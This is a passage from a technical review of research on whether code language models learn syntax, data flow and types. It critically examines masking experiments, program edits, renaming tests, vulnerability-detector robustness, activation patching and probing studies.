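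Scenario G of the do_code study is probably the SyntaxEval experiment reported again, not a replication. Palacio and colleagues masked 8,299 Python methods in the same way and also found that random masks did less damage. Of the 33 effects they list, 31 match SyntaxEval's CodeBERT figures to within 0.001, and the two papers share several authors.

### Adjusting for what is already equal

The seven covariates all describe whole snippets, and every snippet appears in both groups, as with the deleted comments in the do_code study. The covariates are already balanced, so the adjusted difference should equal the raw one. The structural causal model therefore adds almost nothing to the raw comparison.

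One of scenario G's results is hard to reconcile with this. For identifiers, the correlation between the kind of mask and Jaccard similarity was 0.002, so the two groups had almost the same average score, yet the estimated effect was −0.075. Adjustment should not create a difference that large between balanced groups, so the two numbers may come from different samples or calculations.

Palacio and colleagues also took the negative correlations and negative effects as showing no confounding. For `for` clauses, the correlation was −0.42 and the effect was −0.053. In their scenario on the number of layers, they had treated a similar contrast between correlation and effect as proof of confounding.

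The two masks differ in the tokens they hide. A random mask tends to hide tokens that are common in the program, including many brackets, commas and colons, whereas a mask for comparisons always hides an operator such as `<`. How common a token is, how easily it can be predicted from its neighbours and whether an adjacent token is also masked are token-level covariates, which measurements of the whole snippet cannot replace.

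Recent work suggests that these differences are large. *Adaptive Critical Token-Aware Retrieval for Repository-Level Code Generation* (2026) found that code models' errors and uncertainty occur mostly at identifiers and keywords, and that the models get keywords wrong more often than expected. *Rethinking Neural Decompilation* (2026) ranks the correct token among all the tokens the model might have chosen, and does so separately for identifiers, keywords, literal values, operators and punctuation.

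Velasco and colleagues also point to the wider spread of scores under syntax masks (a standard deviation of 0.21 for CodeBERTa, against 0.17 for the control) as a sign that the models are less confident there. Some of that difference comes from the procedure, because each control score is an average over 20 random masks, and averages vary less than single results.

### How much of a loop disappears?

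In the six-line program from the start of this report, the `for` statement covers lines 3 and 4:

```
for price in prices:
    total += price
```

Velasco and colleagues write that they mask the "associated tokens" of a node type. For the `for` statement, this could mean every token in the statement, a continuous stretch of 8 of the program's 32 tokens, or only the tokens that belong to the `for` statement itself, which are `for`, `in` and the colon.

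Their results fit the first reading better. A `for` clause inside a list expression, as in `[p * 2 for p in prices]`, contains the same two keywords as a `for` statement but no indented body. For CodeBERTa, the effect of hiding the clause was −0.059, less than a quarter of the effect of hiding `for` statements. The extra colon in a `for` statement is unlikely to explain that difference. Velasco and colleagues suggest that `for` statements are hard because their blocks contain other types of node, which makes most sense if the blocks were hidden too.

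If so, the control differs from the syntax mask in a second way. When eight of 32 tokens are masked at random, nearly every masked token has at least one visible neighbour, while the six middle tokens of an eight-token gap have none. BERT-style models learn to predict each hidden token from the visible ones, independently of the other hidden tokens. Their predictions for a long gap may therefore not fit together, and the parser may find no loop.

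It is also unclear whether the lists used for scoring contain only the types of the nodes or also their text. If they contain only types, replacing `total` with `count` does not lower the score, because both are identifiers. That would help explain why identifiers were the only type that CodeBERTa restored slightly better than random tokens.

### A perfect grammarian that fails the test

Suppose a model has learned Python's grammar perfectly and always produces code that parses. It predicts the original token whenever the visible tokens allow only one grammatical choice, and half of the time when they allow several.

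In a hypothetical function of 100 tokens, 40 (mostly brackets, commas and colons) have only one grammatical choice when their neighbours are visible. If ten tokens are masked at random, on average four will be of this kind. A model that restores those four and half of the other six gets seven right. If the ten masked tokens are all operators, the model restores only five, because the grammar allows `<` wherever it allows `>`. If they are consecutive and make up a loop, the model has even less context and might restore only three.

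For simplicity, suppose the tree has 100 distinct nodes and each wrong token replaces one of them with a new one. Seven correct answers and three wrong ones leave 97 shared nodes and three unique to each tree, so the Jaccard similarity is 97/103.

| Hidden tokens | Restored | Jaccard similarity | Difference from random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 at random | 7 | 97/103 = 0.94 | |
| 10 operators | 5 | 95/105 = 0.90 | −0.04 |
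| a loop of 10 tokens | 3 | 93/107 = 0.87 | −0.07 |

By SyntaxEval's criterion, both negative effects count as evidence against this model having learned syntax, although its grammar is flawless. The criterion can also produce false positives. A program that fills every gap with `)` would restore all hidden closing parentheses but very few random tokens, so it would show a positive effect for parentheses without using any grammar.

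The estimates show that some parts of a program are harder to restore than a random selection of its tokens, but they are not evidence that the models failed to learn syntax. A more direct measure of syntactic knowledge would be how often the restored program parses, or how often the restored node has the right type, even if its tokens differ from the original.

The first of these measures can tell us little more about newer models that write code from left to right. *Grammar-Based Code Representation* (2025) reports that two ordinary token-based models, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, produced syntactically correct code nearly 100% of the time. This shows that such models can follow the grammar, but it doesn't explain how they do it.

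### Changing the program around the gap

Ahmed and colleagues always hid a comparison operator in a Java condition and changed the code around it. The right answer was one of `==`, `!=`, `<`, `>`, `<=` and `>=`. All six are usually grammatical in the same place, so a model can't identify the right one from grammar alone.

They made two main edits, both of which preserve what the program does:

- A block swap exchanges the two branches of an if-else statement and reverses the condition. "If `a == b`, return true, otherwise false" becomes "if `a != b`, return false, otherwise true".
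- An operand swap exchanges the two sides of the comparison, so that `low <= high` becomes `high >= low`.

The edited program has the same tokens as the original except for the operator. A model that always predicts the most common operator, or repeats its prediction for the original program, will therefore get many of the edited programs wrong.

The programs came from the test portion of CodeSearchNet, and CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT were trained on other portions. RoBERTa, trained on English, served as a comparison. The table gives accuracy as a percentage. "Both" is the share of programs for which the model restored the operator correctly both before and after the edit.

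| Edit | Model | Original | Edited | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block swap | RoBERTa | 48.1 | 29.0 | 1.9 |
| | CodeBERT | 84.6 | 63.7 | 59.0 |
| | GraphCodeBERT | 88.0 | 68.3 | 65.2 |
| Operand swap | RoBERTa | 52.6 | 13.0 | 10.4 |
| | CodeBERT | 93.5 | 88.0 | 86.8 |
| | GraphCodeBERT | 95.3 | 92.1 | 90.7 |

As a baseline, Ahmed and colleagues drew operators at random in proportion to their frequency in the training data. This never scored above 38% in 1,000 simulations. The baseline is weak because always answering `==` would be right for about half of the original programs. That strategy would score only about 27% after a block swap, however, and could never get both versions of a program right. RoBERTa's block-swap results are close to what always answering `==` would produce. CodeBERT's 59% and GraphCodeBERT's 65% are far from it, so something in the branches must be influencing their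 answers.

### Where frequency still matters

The operand-swap test is much easier than its 90.7% result suggests. Swapping the operands of `==` or `!=` leaves the operator unchanged, so `a == b` becomes `b == a`. By Ahmed and colleagues' counts, these two operators make up about 84% of the operand-swap tests. In the other 1,400 or so, where the operator has to change, GraphCodeBERT's accuracy fell from about 84% to 59%.

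Even the 59% is better than frequency would predict. The original programs in this group used `<` more than twice as often as `>`. When the swap turned `<` into `>`, GraphCodeBERT still gave the less common `>` in 67% of cases.

In a block swap the operator always has to change, and here the breakdown by operator shows frequency at work:

| Correct operator after the block swap | GraphCodeBERT's accuracy |
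|---|---|
| `==` (was `!=`) | 98% |
| `!=` (was `==`) | 71% |
| `>=` (was `<`) | 21% |
| `<=` (was `>`) | 9% |

The model was most accurate when the edit required the most common operator and least accurate when it required a rare one. Ahmed and colleagues found that it often predicted `>` where `>=` was correct. These predictions reversed the comparison, as the meaning requires, but used the more common operator. They attribute the errors to the rarity of `>=` and `<=`, which were the original operator in only about 25 tests each.

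These errors also show why restoring the exact token is a poor measure of a model's knowledge of syntax. According to the same counts, GraphCodeBERT predicted one of the six comparison operators in all but about one of the 1,172 block-swap programs in the breakdown. SyntaxEval could count `>` in place of `>=` as a failure to restore a syntactic node, although the program still parses and the token is of the right kind.

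### Meaning, or a longer-range pattern?

The frequency of single tokens does not explain the block-swap results, but the frequency of token combinations might. Java code often returns early or throws an error after `x == null` and uses `x` after `x != null`. A model could learn this pattern without representing what the program computes.

Ahmed and colleagues ran several checks that limit such explanations. GraphCodeBERT's accuracy on both versions of the block-swap programs was 65.2% without further changes.

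- Renaming local variables to `var1`, `var2` and so on left it at 64.6%. The model evidently did not depend on those names, although method names stayed as they were.
- Moving the comparison out of the `if` and into a separate Boolean variable lowered it to 52.5%.
- Showing the model only ten tokens on each side of the operator lowered it to 31.4%. With the 50 tokens after the operator and none before, it was 54.6%. Most of the useful information was therefore in the code that follows the condition, which is also where a programmer would look.
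- In 55% of the programs, neither version of the condition occurred anywhere in the training data. Accuracy on these was 53.1%, compared with 85.0% when both versions occurred there.

The last result rules out memorising whole conditions as the full explanation, but an unseen condition can be made of familiar pieces. For example, `order.customer == null` may never have occurred in the training data, but `== null` certainly did.

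Ahmed and colleagues also compared the vectors that summarise whole programs. Swapping the branches without changing the operator gives a program that looks more like the original than the correctly edited one does, but behaves differently. The vector of the correctly edited program was still closer to the original's, by 28% on average in CodeBERT and 16% in GraphCodeBERT. This is consistent with the vectors reflecting what a program does. It is also consistent with them reflecting how unusual the code is, because a program that uses `x` only when `x` is null looks wrong as well as behaving differently.

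The evidence therefore does not fully support the conclusion that code models have a robust representation of what programs compute. The block swaps do establish that the models' predictions respond to the relation between a condition and its branches, even with new variable names and unfamiliar conditions. This is evidence that the models use that relation when making predictions.

### Matching tokens by how guessable they are

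SyntaxEval's question could have a fair answer if the hidden tokens differed in their syntactic role and in as little else as possible. Two properties matter most, how common a token is and how well its immediate neighbours predict it. An n-gram model measures the second by counting short sequences. For sequences of three tokens,

p(w₃ | w₁ w₂) = count(w₁ w₂ w₃) / count(w₁ w₂)

If `for i` occurs 1,000 times in the training data and `in` follows it 990 times, a trigram model gives `in` a probability of 0.99. The model has no syntax tree and considers only the previous two tokens.

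N-gram models are a strong baseline for code. Hindle and colleagues showed in 2012 that these models predict code even better than they predict English, as *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025) recounts. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) cites later work in which simple n-gram models beat CodeBERT and CodeLlama at detecting altered code.

A matched test would hide one token at a time and compare the model's accuracy on each syntax token with its accuracy on a non-syntax token from the same snippet. The two tokens would have about the same frequency and n-gram score, and the model's tokenizer would split both into the same number of pieces. Any remaining difference in accuracy could not come from these three properties.

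The matching has two limits. Few tokens are as common as `for` or `:`, so many syntax tokens would have no match, and the result would not cover them. The n-gram score also reflects some grammar, since `in` often follows `for i` because the grammar requires it. Matching on the score therefore removes this local part of syntax along with the surface cue. The test would then show whether a model knows more syntax than can be learned from three neighbouring tokens, such as which of several open brackets to close.

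No code study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have matched hidden tokens on both properties. *Evaluation of LLMs on Syntax-Aware Code Fill-in-the-Middle Tasks*, the test of generative models most similar to SyntaxEval, had 15 models fill gaps chosen by syntax. It found that training methods and data quality mattered more than model size, but this finding concerns differences between models, not between kinds of token.

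Research on English has gone further, mostly with minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ only in whether they are grammatical. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) found that the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair are correlated. A sentence's probability therefore reflects much besides grammar, so tests of grammar have to compare sentences within a pair. Word frequency can affect even this comparison. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) found that language models score much lower on such pairs when the words are rare than when they are common, and *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tests whether models' preferences hold when the same grammatical contrasts are built from words in fixed frequency ranges.

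*Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) compares 50 ordinary sentences with 50 equally grammatical sentences that use rarer words and 50 ungrammatical ones. The same comparison would suit code well. In Python, the ordinary version could be `for price in prices:`, the rare one `for zq7 in prices:` and the ungrammatical one `for price prices in:`. A model that had learned only which tokens are common might give the strange name a lower probability than the broken word order, whereas one that had learned the grammar should give the broken order the lower probability.

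## Data flow tested by editing programs and renaming variables

Names often suggest where a value came from or what a function returns. To test whether a model relies on them, researchers can rename the variables and keep the data flow, or change the data flow and keep the names. Here are both edits on a function that adds a delivery charge of 5 to an order:

```
# original
def order_total(price, quantity):
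    subtotal = price * quantity
    total = subtotal + 5
    return total

# renamed
def f(a, b):
    c = a * b
    d = c + 5
    return d

# data flow changed
def order_total(price, quantity):
    subtotal = price * quantity
    total = price + 5
    return total
```

For a price of 10 and a quantity of 3, the original and renamed functions return 35, and the function with the changed data flow returns 15. A model that traces the values gets all three right, but one that relies on names should struggle with the renamed function and answer 35 for the changed one, because an order total normally covers the whole order.

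Neither edit alone can show that a model tracks data flow. A model could pass the renaming test by matching a familiar sequence of operators, without tracking which variables each line uses. It could also change its answer after a data-flow edit because its output is sensitive to any change in the input. Most of the studies below use only edits that preserve what the program does.

### Five edits to half-finished programs

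Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?*, edited the reference solutions to programming problems, then cut the original and the edited version at the same place. Ten models with 7 to 340 billion parameters, from the StarCoder, Llama 2, Code Llama and PaLM 2 families, completed both versions, and the researchers ran the results against tests. The effect of an edit on one problem is

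|A(edited) − A(original)|

where A is the share of completions that pass. The table gives the range of average effects across the ten models, in percentage points.

| Edit | Short exercises | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| Rename variables to random strings | 12–25 | 13–29 |
| Shuffle the existing names among the variables | 15–29 | 16–25 |
| Negate an `if` condition and swap its branches | 16–25 | 26–33 |
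| Swap two independent statements | 5–13 | 5–13 |
| Split one variable into two ("data flow") | 5–22 | 18–34 |

Hooda and colleagues concluded that the models lack an understanding of control flow and data flow. Their measure makes the models look somewhat worse than they are, because it takes the absolute value of each change, so improvements count the same as declines, and any random variation between completions adds to the effect. Swapping independent statements gives a rough estimate of the effect of a harmless edit. For the largest Code Llama on the short exercises, that effect was about 5 points, compared with 13 for random names, so perhaps 8 points are due to the names themselves.

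The data-flow edit also renames a variable. Suppose a program stores a list in `items` and later overwrites it with the sorted list. The edit gives the sorted list a random name, such as `qxvzt`, from that point on. To complete the program, the model has to use `qxvzt`, because `items` still holds the unsorted list. This tests whether the model can track which variable holds the current value, but the random string could also cause errors. Renaming `items` to a random string throughout the same programs would measure the effect of the random string alone.

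Comparing the data-flow row with the random-names row is inconclusive because the two edits apply to different sets of problems. For eight of the ten models, the data-flow edit had a smaller effect than random names on the short exercises and a larger effect on the competition problems. The figures for the short exercises come from only 22 pairs of programs.

Token frequency also matters here. StarCoder's success rate fell by 17 points when the `if` edit replaced `>` with the rarer `<=`, but by only 1.5 points when the edit replaced `<=` with `>`.

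### Vulnerability detectors that depend on layout

A vulnerability detector labels a function as vulnerable or clean. In *Broken Promises*, Imgrund, Ganz and colleagues (2023) trained several detectors on a large collection of C and C++ functions and tested them on edited code that still contained every vulnerability. CodeT5+ and LineVul are transformers that read the code as text, while ReVeal is a network that receives it as a graph. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on vulnerable and clean functions. Random guessing gives 50%.

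| Test code | CodeT5+ | LineVul | ReVeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.6 | 93.1 | 63.6 |
| Reformatted in Google's style | 59.2 | 59.0 | 63.5 |
| Reformatted, comments removed, variables renamed at random | 50.7 | 50.4 | 62.3 |
| Obfuscated, with extra statements and disguised numbers | 53.6 | 52.1 | 50.5 |

Reformatting changes neither names nor data flow, yet it lowered the transformers' scores by about 35 points. Also removing comments and renaming variables lowered them by another 8 or 9. If the study had not reported reformatting separately, a reader might have attributed the whole drop of more than 40 points to the names. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that the detectors relied on layout than that they relied on names.

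Imgrund and colleagues present the edits as causal interventions. In their graph, the code determines both the features that make it vulnerable and artifacts such as coding style, control-flow habits and names. Both affect the detector's prediction. To remove the artifacts' influence, they apply the adjustment formula from the do_code study to the edited versions of the code. A version's weight depends on its probability under a generative language model, so more natural versions count for more. The resulting "causal accuracy" was 59.1% for CodeT5+, 58.7% for LineVul and 64.2% for ReVeal.

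The framing fits the dataset because projects differ in both coding style and share of vulnerable functions, which makes the project a confounder in the strict sense. But the graph doesn't determine which edits to include, and the result depends on that choice. To compute the causal accuracy, Imgrund and colleagues average the predictions for each function before scoring them, so it is not an average of the accuracies in the table. Averaging predictions can cancel out errors, which would explain why ReVeal's causal accuracy is higher than its accuracy on any single version.

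They tried three countermeasures:

- Using graph networks in place of transformers. One of these, CGIN, learns to give the right label even when the irrelevant part of a function's graph comes from another function. Its causal accuracy was 61.6%.
- Splitting the code into tokens separated by single spaces, which removes the layout. Reformatting then had almost no effect, but accuracy on the original code was only 59.5% for CodeT5+ and 65.2% for LineVul.
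- Converting all the training code to one style. This gave the best causal accuracy, 65.4% for CodeT5+ and 67.5% for LineVul.

A test on vulnerabilities from two other projects, Chromium and Debian, supports using a single style. LineVul scored 50% on this test after ordinary training, 55% with separated tokens and 64% with a single style. Those functions had not been edited, so the improvement can't be a side effect of the researchers' edits.

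In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme compared vulnerable functions with their patched versions. A patch usually changes the correct label but keeps most of the names and layout. The best detectors could not distinguish the two versions, although they reached up to 70% accuracy on ordinary test data. Their accuracy must therefore have come largely from features that a patch leaves in place. Size and complexity may be among these features, because a classifier given only code metrics did as well as language models in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*.

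### What a causal graph adds to edited prompts

A code-generation prompt often contains a task description, a function header and a few input-output examples. *CodeSCM* (Gupta, Bhatt and Jana, 2025) uses a causal graph to separate the influence of four parts of the prompt: the description, the code structure in the header, the names in the header, and the examples. In the graph, these parts affect the generated program through two latent (not directly observed) variables, the meaning of the prompt's natural language and the meaning of its code. The description affects the language meaning, the structure and the examples affect the code meaning, and the names affect both.

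Gupta and colleagues estimate two effects for each part:

total effect = accuracy with the full prompt − accuracy with the part removed

direct effect = accuracy with the full prompt − accuracy with the part edited but its meaning kept

Gupta and colleagues remove the names by, for instance, calling the function `func`. They edit the names without changing their meaning by putting `func_` in front of the original name. They make similar edits to the code structure by adding a block that never runs, and to the examples by replacing each equality with two inequalities (≥ and ≤). If an edit leaves both meanings unchanged, a change in meaning can't explain any change in accuracy, so they interpret direct effects as spurious associations.

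These are the effects, in percentage points, for GPT-4 Turbo on two sets of Python problems. With the full prompt, it solved 81.7% of HumanEval+ and 72.7% of mMBPP+.

| Part of the prompt | HumanEval+, total | HumanEval+, direct | mMBPP+, total | mMBPP+, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 42.1 | 1.2 | 19.1 | 4.3 |
| Code structure | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| Names | 18.9 | 1.8 | 42.9 | 2.8 |
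| Examples | 5.5 | 2.4 | 12.3 | 6.3 |

The loss of 42.9 points from changing a function's name may exaggerate how heavily the model relies on names. If the model had lost the meaning of the task, one would expect more programs that run but give wrong results. But the share of failures due to wrong results fell by 31 points, while the share due to runtime errors rose by 32. Some programs may have failed because they defined or called a function under the wrong name. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote the original function name in 7.2% of the mMBPP+ problems and 11.5% of the HumanEval+ problems after the researchers had removed it. It had probably seen these problems in training, so a familiar name may help it recall a solution as well as understand the task.

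The graph adds an interpretation to the edits but no further measurement, since both formulas reduce to differences in accuracy that can be calculated without it. As with the deleted comments in the do_code study, there is also little confounding to remove. The latent variables are the weak point, because Gupta and colleagues modelled them on how a human would understand the prompt, and accuracy alone can't show whether an edit left the model's own interpretation unchanged. If a model misreads the block that never runs, for example, the edit has changed the code meaning, and the formula wrongly counts the loss of accuracy as a direct effect. Accuracy also can't show that there are exactly two meanings, or that the examples don't also affect the language meaning.

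If direct effects measure a lasting property of the model, different harmless edits should give similar results. But with WizardCoder on mMBPP+, a second set of edits raised the direct effect of the examples from 0.75 to 3.23 points, or from about 3 problems to 13. The examples then replaced the code structure as the part with the largest direct effect of the four.

### Missing data flow or unfamiliar text?

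The main objection to renaming tests is that renaming also makes a program unusual. Few programmers call a variable `qxvzt`, so a model may do worse on the renamed program because it has seen little code like it, even if it can follow data flow.

Similar doubts apply to edited prompts of any kind. In Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), *Compared to What?*, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of medical questions when the researchers switched the patient's gender, and to 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence. They recommend comparing every edit with a harmless one that changes about the same number of tokens.

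For names, the most useful comparison is between uninformative ones, which look strange but don't suggest a wrong answer, and misleading ones, which are ordinary words that do. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) asked models to predict the output of 20 short functions, which doesn't depend on local names, and compared them with 50 computer science students from an earlier study. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

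| | Original names | Uninformative names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 |
| Students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 |

Unfamiliar names barely lowered these two models' scores, while misleading names lowered them by 11 or 12 points. The models can evidently work out many outputs without informative names, so the drop is poor evidence that they can't follow data flow. It suggests that they sometimes go by the names even when the code does something else. The other five models scored too low on the original code to show much, and 20 functions is a small sample.

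Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, used four kinds of names and included an edit close to the harmless one that Yang and colleagues recommend. Models completed partial functions without seeing a description of the task. The table shows the percentage of completed programs that passed the tests.

| Model | Original names | Similar names | Placeholders (`var0`) | Names from another program |
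|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.9 | 61.4 | 65.4 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 62.2 | 52.3 | 58.3 | 40.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2 | 83.1 | 89.4 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.2 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 73.2 |

Names from another program lowered every model's score the most. The similar names, which were supposed to be harmless, lowered scores more than placeholders did, perhaps because some of them suggested something different from the originals. The measured effect of misleading names can therefore depend heavily on the baseline. GPT-4o-mini scored 15 points lower with these misleading names than with the original names, but only 3 points lower than with similar ones. For DeepSeek-Coder-V2, the drop was large against either baseline, at 29 and 26 points.

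Misleading names are also unnatural, since few programs in the training data calculate a maximum and call it `average`, so errors could come from unfamiliarity rather than reliance on names. Unfamiliar text should produce errors of many kinds, whereas reliance on names should produce the particular errors that the names suggest. Shen and colleagues had models choose between the correct description of a program and the description of the program that the misleading names came from. Three of the four models chose correctly more than 98% of the time with placeholders but only 73% to 79% of the time with misleading names, so the misleading names led them toward the specific wrong answer that those names suggested.

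Descriptions are about what a programmer intended, though, and names are legitimate evidence of that. *When Names Disappear* (2025) removes names to measure how much a model's grasp of intent depends on them. Such dependence is sensible when the names are reliable. Shen and colleagues instead asked for a variable's type in cases where the surrounding code determined it, and found that changing the variable's name made no significant difference.

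Training on renamed programs is another way to separate the explanations. It makes the strange names familiar, so it should close the gap if unfamiliarity is the whole problem. Shen and colleagues report that the gap persisted after the prompt changes and fine-tuning they tried, though other training methods might do better. A researcher could also compare renamed and original programs to which a language model assigns equal probability. Imgrund and colleagues calculated the necessary probabilities but used them only as weights.

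Most of these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) tested a newer one, Claude Opus 4.6, and reports that wrong but plausible names could remain in the code when the model rewrote disguised programs in readable form. But the model may have kept these names simply because they were already there, even if it understood what the code did.

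### Following a misleading word through the model

A study can avoid strange names altogether by changing one ordinary word. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, wrote 45 short Python programs, each in three versions. In the aligned version, the names and comments agree with the code. A second version changes a name or comment, for example from "even" to "odd", and a third changes the code instead, for example from `== 0` to `== 1` in a test of whether a number is even. The last two contain the same kind of conflict but reach it by opposite edits. Four models predicted the output, with these accuracies in per cent:

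| Model | Aligned | Name or comment changed | Code changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 88.9 | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4 | 64.4 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 73.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.8 | 35.6 | 33.3 |

Unfamiliar text probably doesn't explain drops this large, because the edits change only one or two small pieces of the program and use ordinary words and symbols. Many of the wrong answers also matched what the name or comment suggested. But when a program can return only true or false, every wrong answer matches the misleading word, so the match adds no evidence beyond the drop itself.

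The size of the drop partly reflects how Abdelsalam and colleagues chose the programs. They kept a pair only if at least one of the four models answered the aligned version correctly but followed the misleading word in the conflicting version. The average loss of 39.7 points therefore comes from programs that had already misled at least one of these models, and a random sample of misleading comments would probably cause a smaller drop.

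To trace the effect inside the models, they used activation patching between two versions of a program, one token and one layer at a time, and measured how far the output moved toward that of the source run:

recovery = (m_patched − m_unpatched) / (m_source − m_unpatched)

Here m measures how strongly a run favours one of two possible outputs over the other. A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a recovery of 1 means it moved the preference all the way to that of the source run.

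Patching worked best at the changed word or symbol around layer 2, where median recovery was 1.01, and at the last token before the answer around layers 23 to 26, where it was 1.00. Both results are close to what any edit should produce. Replacing the changed word's state at an early layer is almost the same as replacing the word, and the last token's state must eventually contain the information that determines the answer.

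The results for the tokens in between are more informative. A few of these tokens, typically one per run, had a median recovery of 0.52 around layers 10 and 11. In the test for even numbers, one such token was the `0` in the condition. Changing "even" to "odd" elsewhere in the program thus altered the model's hidden state at that unchanged token, and the altered state influenced the answer. This is evidence that the model uses the misleading word.

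Patching doesn't show what the state at `0` represents. It might contain the model's interpretation of the condition, or just a copy of the word "odd" on its way to the answer. Abdelsalam and colleagues suggest tracing which components move the information from token to token. Patching from a program with a neutral word in place of "odd" would also help separate the effect of the word's meaning from the effect of changing any word.

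## Types: probes under misleading names and steering of predictions

A variable's name is one cue to its type, but code can contain three others. An annotation such as `count: int` gives the type explicitly. A literal (a value written directly in the code) usually shows its type by its form, since strings have quotation marks and floats have a decimal point. Sometimes the type follows only from the operations, as with the division that makes `average` a float in the six-line program.

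A model can get the type from a name, an annotation or a literal by recognising a word or a symbol, but it has to infer the type from the operations.

### A gap that only one function fits

Gorgone and Carcassi generated programs whose names say nothing about types. TypeProbe, their 2026 study, uses three sets of 90,000 programs: one in Java, one in Python with type annotations and one in Python without. The sets contain the same underlying programs, from one-line functions to functions with conditionals and loops, but each set has its own random names and literals. Every program calls a function whose name is incomplete. Here is an invented example of the same kind, in untyped Python and then in Java (without the class and main method that Java requires):

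```
# untyped Python
def f_k(p):
    return p * 2 + 1
def f_m(q):
    return len(q) > 3
w = 417
z = f_[gap](w)

// Java
static int f_c(int u) { return u * 2 + 1; }
static boolean f_r(String v) { return v.length() > 3; }
int s = 902;
int d = f_[gap](s);
```

The two functions always take different types, so only one fits the argument. In the Python version, `f_k` does arithmetic on its argument and `f_m` computes its argument's length. `w` is a whole number, which has no length, so the missing letter is `k`.

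The models are SantaCoder, with 1.1 billion parameters, and CodeLlama-7B. To fill a gap, each model receives the text before it, the text after it, and then the marker after which it generates the missing piece. Gorgone and Carcassi trained separate linear probes for each layer on the hidden state at that marker. The probes predict which function the program calls, the type of the argument (`w`) and the type of the result (`z`). The eight possible types are strings, Booleans, integers, floats and lists of each.

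Because the control probes scored at about chance, the ceiling on selectivity is 87.5 points for the two type tasks and 50 for the choice of function. These are the scores at the best layer, with training and testing on the same set:

| Task | Model | Java | Typed Python | Untyped Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument type | CodeLlama | 87 | 86 | 84 |
| | SantaCoder | 87 | 86 | 85 |
| Result type | CodeLlama | 91 | 83 | 44 |
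| | SantaCoder | 83 | 79 | 40 |
| Choice of function | CodeLlama | 50 | 47 | 12 |
| | SantaCoder | 47 | 43 | 4 |

The 91 is above the ceiling, so either that control probe scored below chance or the figure is an error.

### What the text gives away

In Java, the types are already in the text. The example has `int d` just before the gap and `int s` on the line above, so a probe can succeed if the hidden state contains copies of those words. Even choosing the function requires only matching the `int` in `int s` to the `int` in `(int u)`. The high scores on Java and typed Python therefore show that information about type words reaches the gap, but not that either model infers types.

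Untyped Python removes these words, and results on the three tasks then differ widely. Performance on argument type stays close to the ceiling. But if the argument gets its value from a literal, as in the example, the digits of `417` reveal the type. The model still has to connect `w` in the call to the line that assigns it, a simple case of data flow, but it doesn't have to infer anything from operations.

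CodeLlama's 44 points for result type correspond to an accuracy of about 56%. Gorgone and Carcassi designed this task to test whether the hidden states reflect the outcome of applying a function to an argument of a given type. But a probe could reach the same accuracy without any information about which function the program calls. Suppose the hidden state reflects the result types of both functions and the probe picks one at random. If the two result types are independent and all eight are equally likely, they coincide one time in eight, and the expected accuracy is

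1/8 + 7/8 × 1/2 = 56.25%

The scores for choosing the function fit this explanation fairly well. On untyped Python, the probe was right 62% of the time for CodeLlama and 54% for SantaCoder, where chance is 50%. The models may do better than their probes, because a linear probe can miss information. Gorgone and Carcassi report probe scores, not how often the models filled the gap correctly.

They put more weight on transfer between languages. Probes trained on Python without type annotations predicted argument types in Java with a selectivity of 73 for SantaCoder and 47 for CodeLlama, so they can't be relying only on type words or only on Python's syntax. They could still be relying on literals, because whole numbers and quoted strings look the same in both languages. Lists are a better test, since `["a", "b"]` in Python becomes `Arrays.asList("a", "b")` in Java. SantaCoder's probes still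 separated most of the list types after transfer, although the quotation marks inside the list are the same in both languages.

Excluding literals would require an argument that gets its type from an operation, as `average` does. A classifier given only the tokens near the call would show how much the literals contribute.

### Attention heads that carry type words

North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo (2025), in *Beyond Syntax*, studied one way a written type can affect how a model processes other parts of a program. They ran Llama 2 7B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 2.8B on generated code in Python, Java and Go, and looked for attention heads that always attend most strongly from a variable's name to the word for its type. Each model had heads that did this in all three languages. Java puts the type before the name (`int x`) and Go puts it after (`x int`), so these heads are unlikely to be just attending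 at a fixed distance from the name.

Probes predicted the type perfectly from the output of these heads. Probes on the full hidden states also worked across languages, with at least 72% accuracy. North and colleagues then set the heads' output to zero and retested the same probes. The accuracy of Python probes on Python code fell from 100% to 55% in Llama 2, 30% in GPT-J and 44% in Pythia. Java probes on Java code still reached 85%, 95% and 98%, respectively.

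North and colleagues conclude that the models represent the meaning of code independently of any one language, but copying would explain much of the same evidence. The programs state their types, and `int` is the same word in all three languages, so probes would transfer between languages if an attention head copied that word to the variable. Copying a type to the right variable is useful, but it is easier than inferring the type.

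The test with zeroed heads is also hard to interpret. The probes were trained on intact hidden states, so any large disturbance might reduce their accuracy. North and colleagues report no comparison with zeroing the same number of other heads. They measured the effect on the probes, not on the code the models write.

### When the names contradict the types

For their second test, Gorgone and Carcassi put the wrong type in every variable's name, such as `var_str` for an integer, and did the same with functions and their return types. They used the same probes as before. The table shows selectivity for argument type, first with random names and then with misleading ones.

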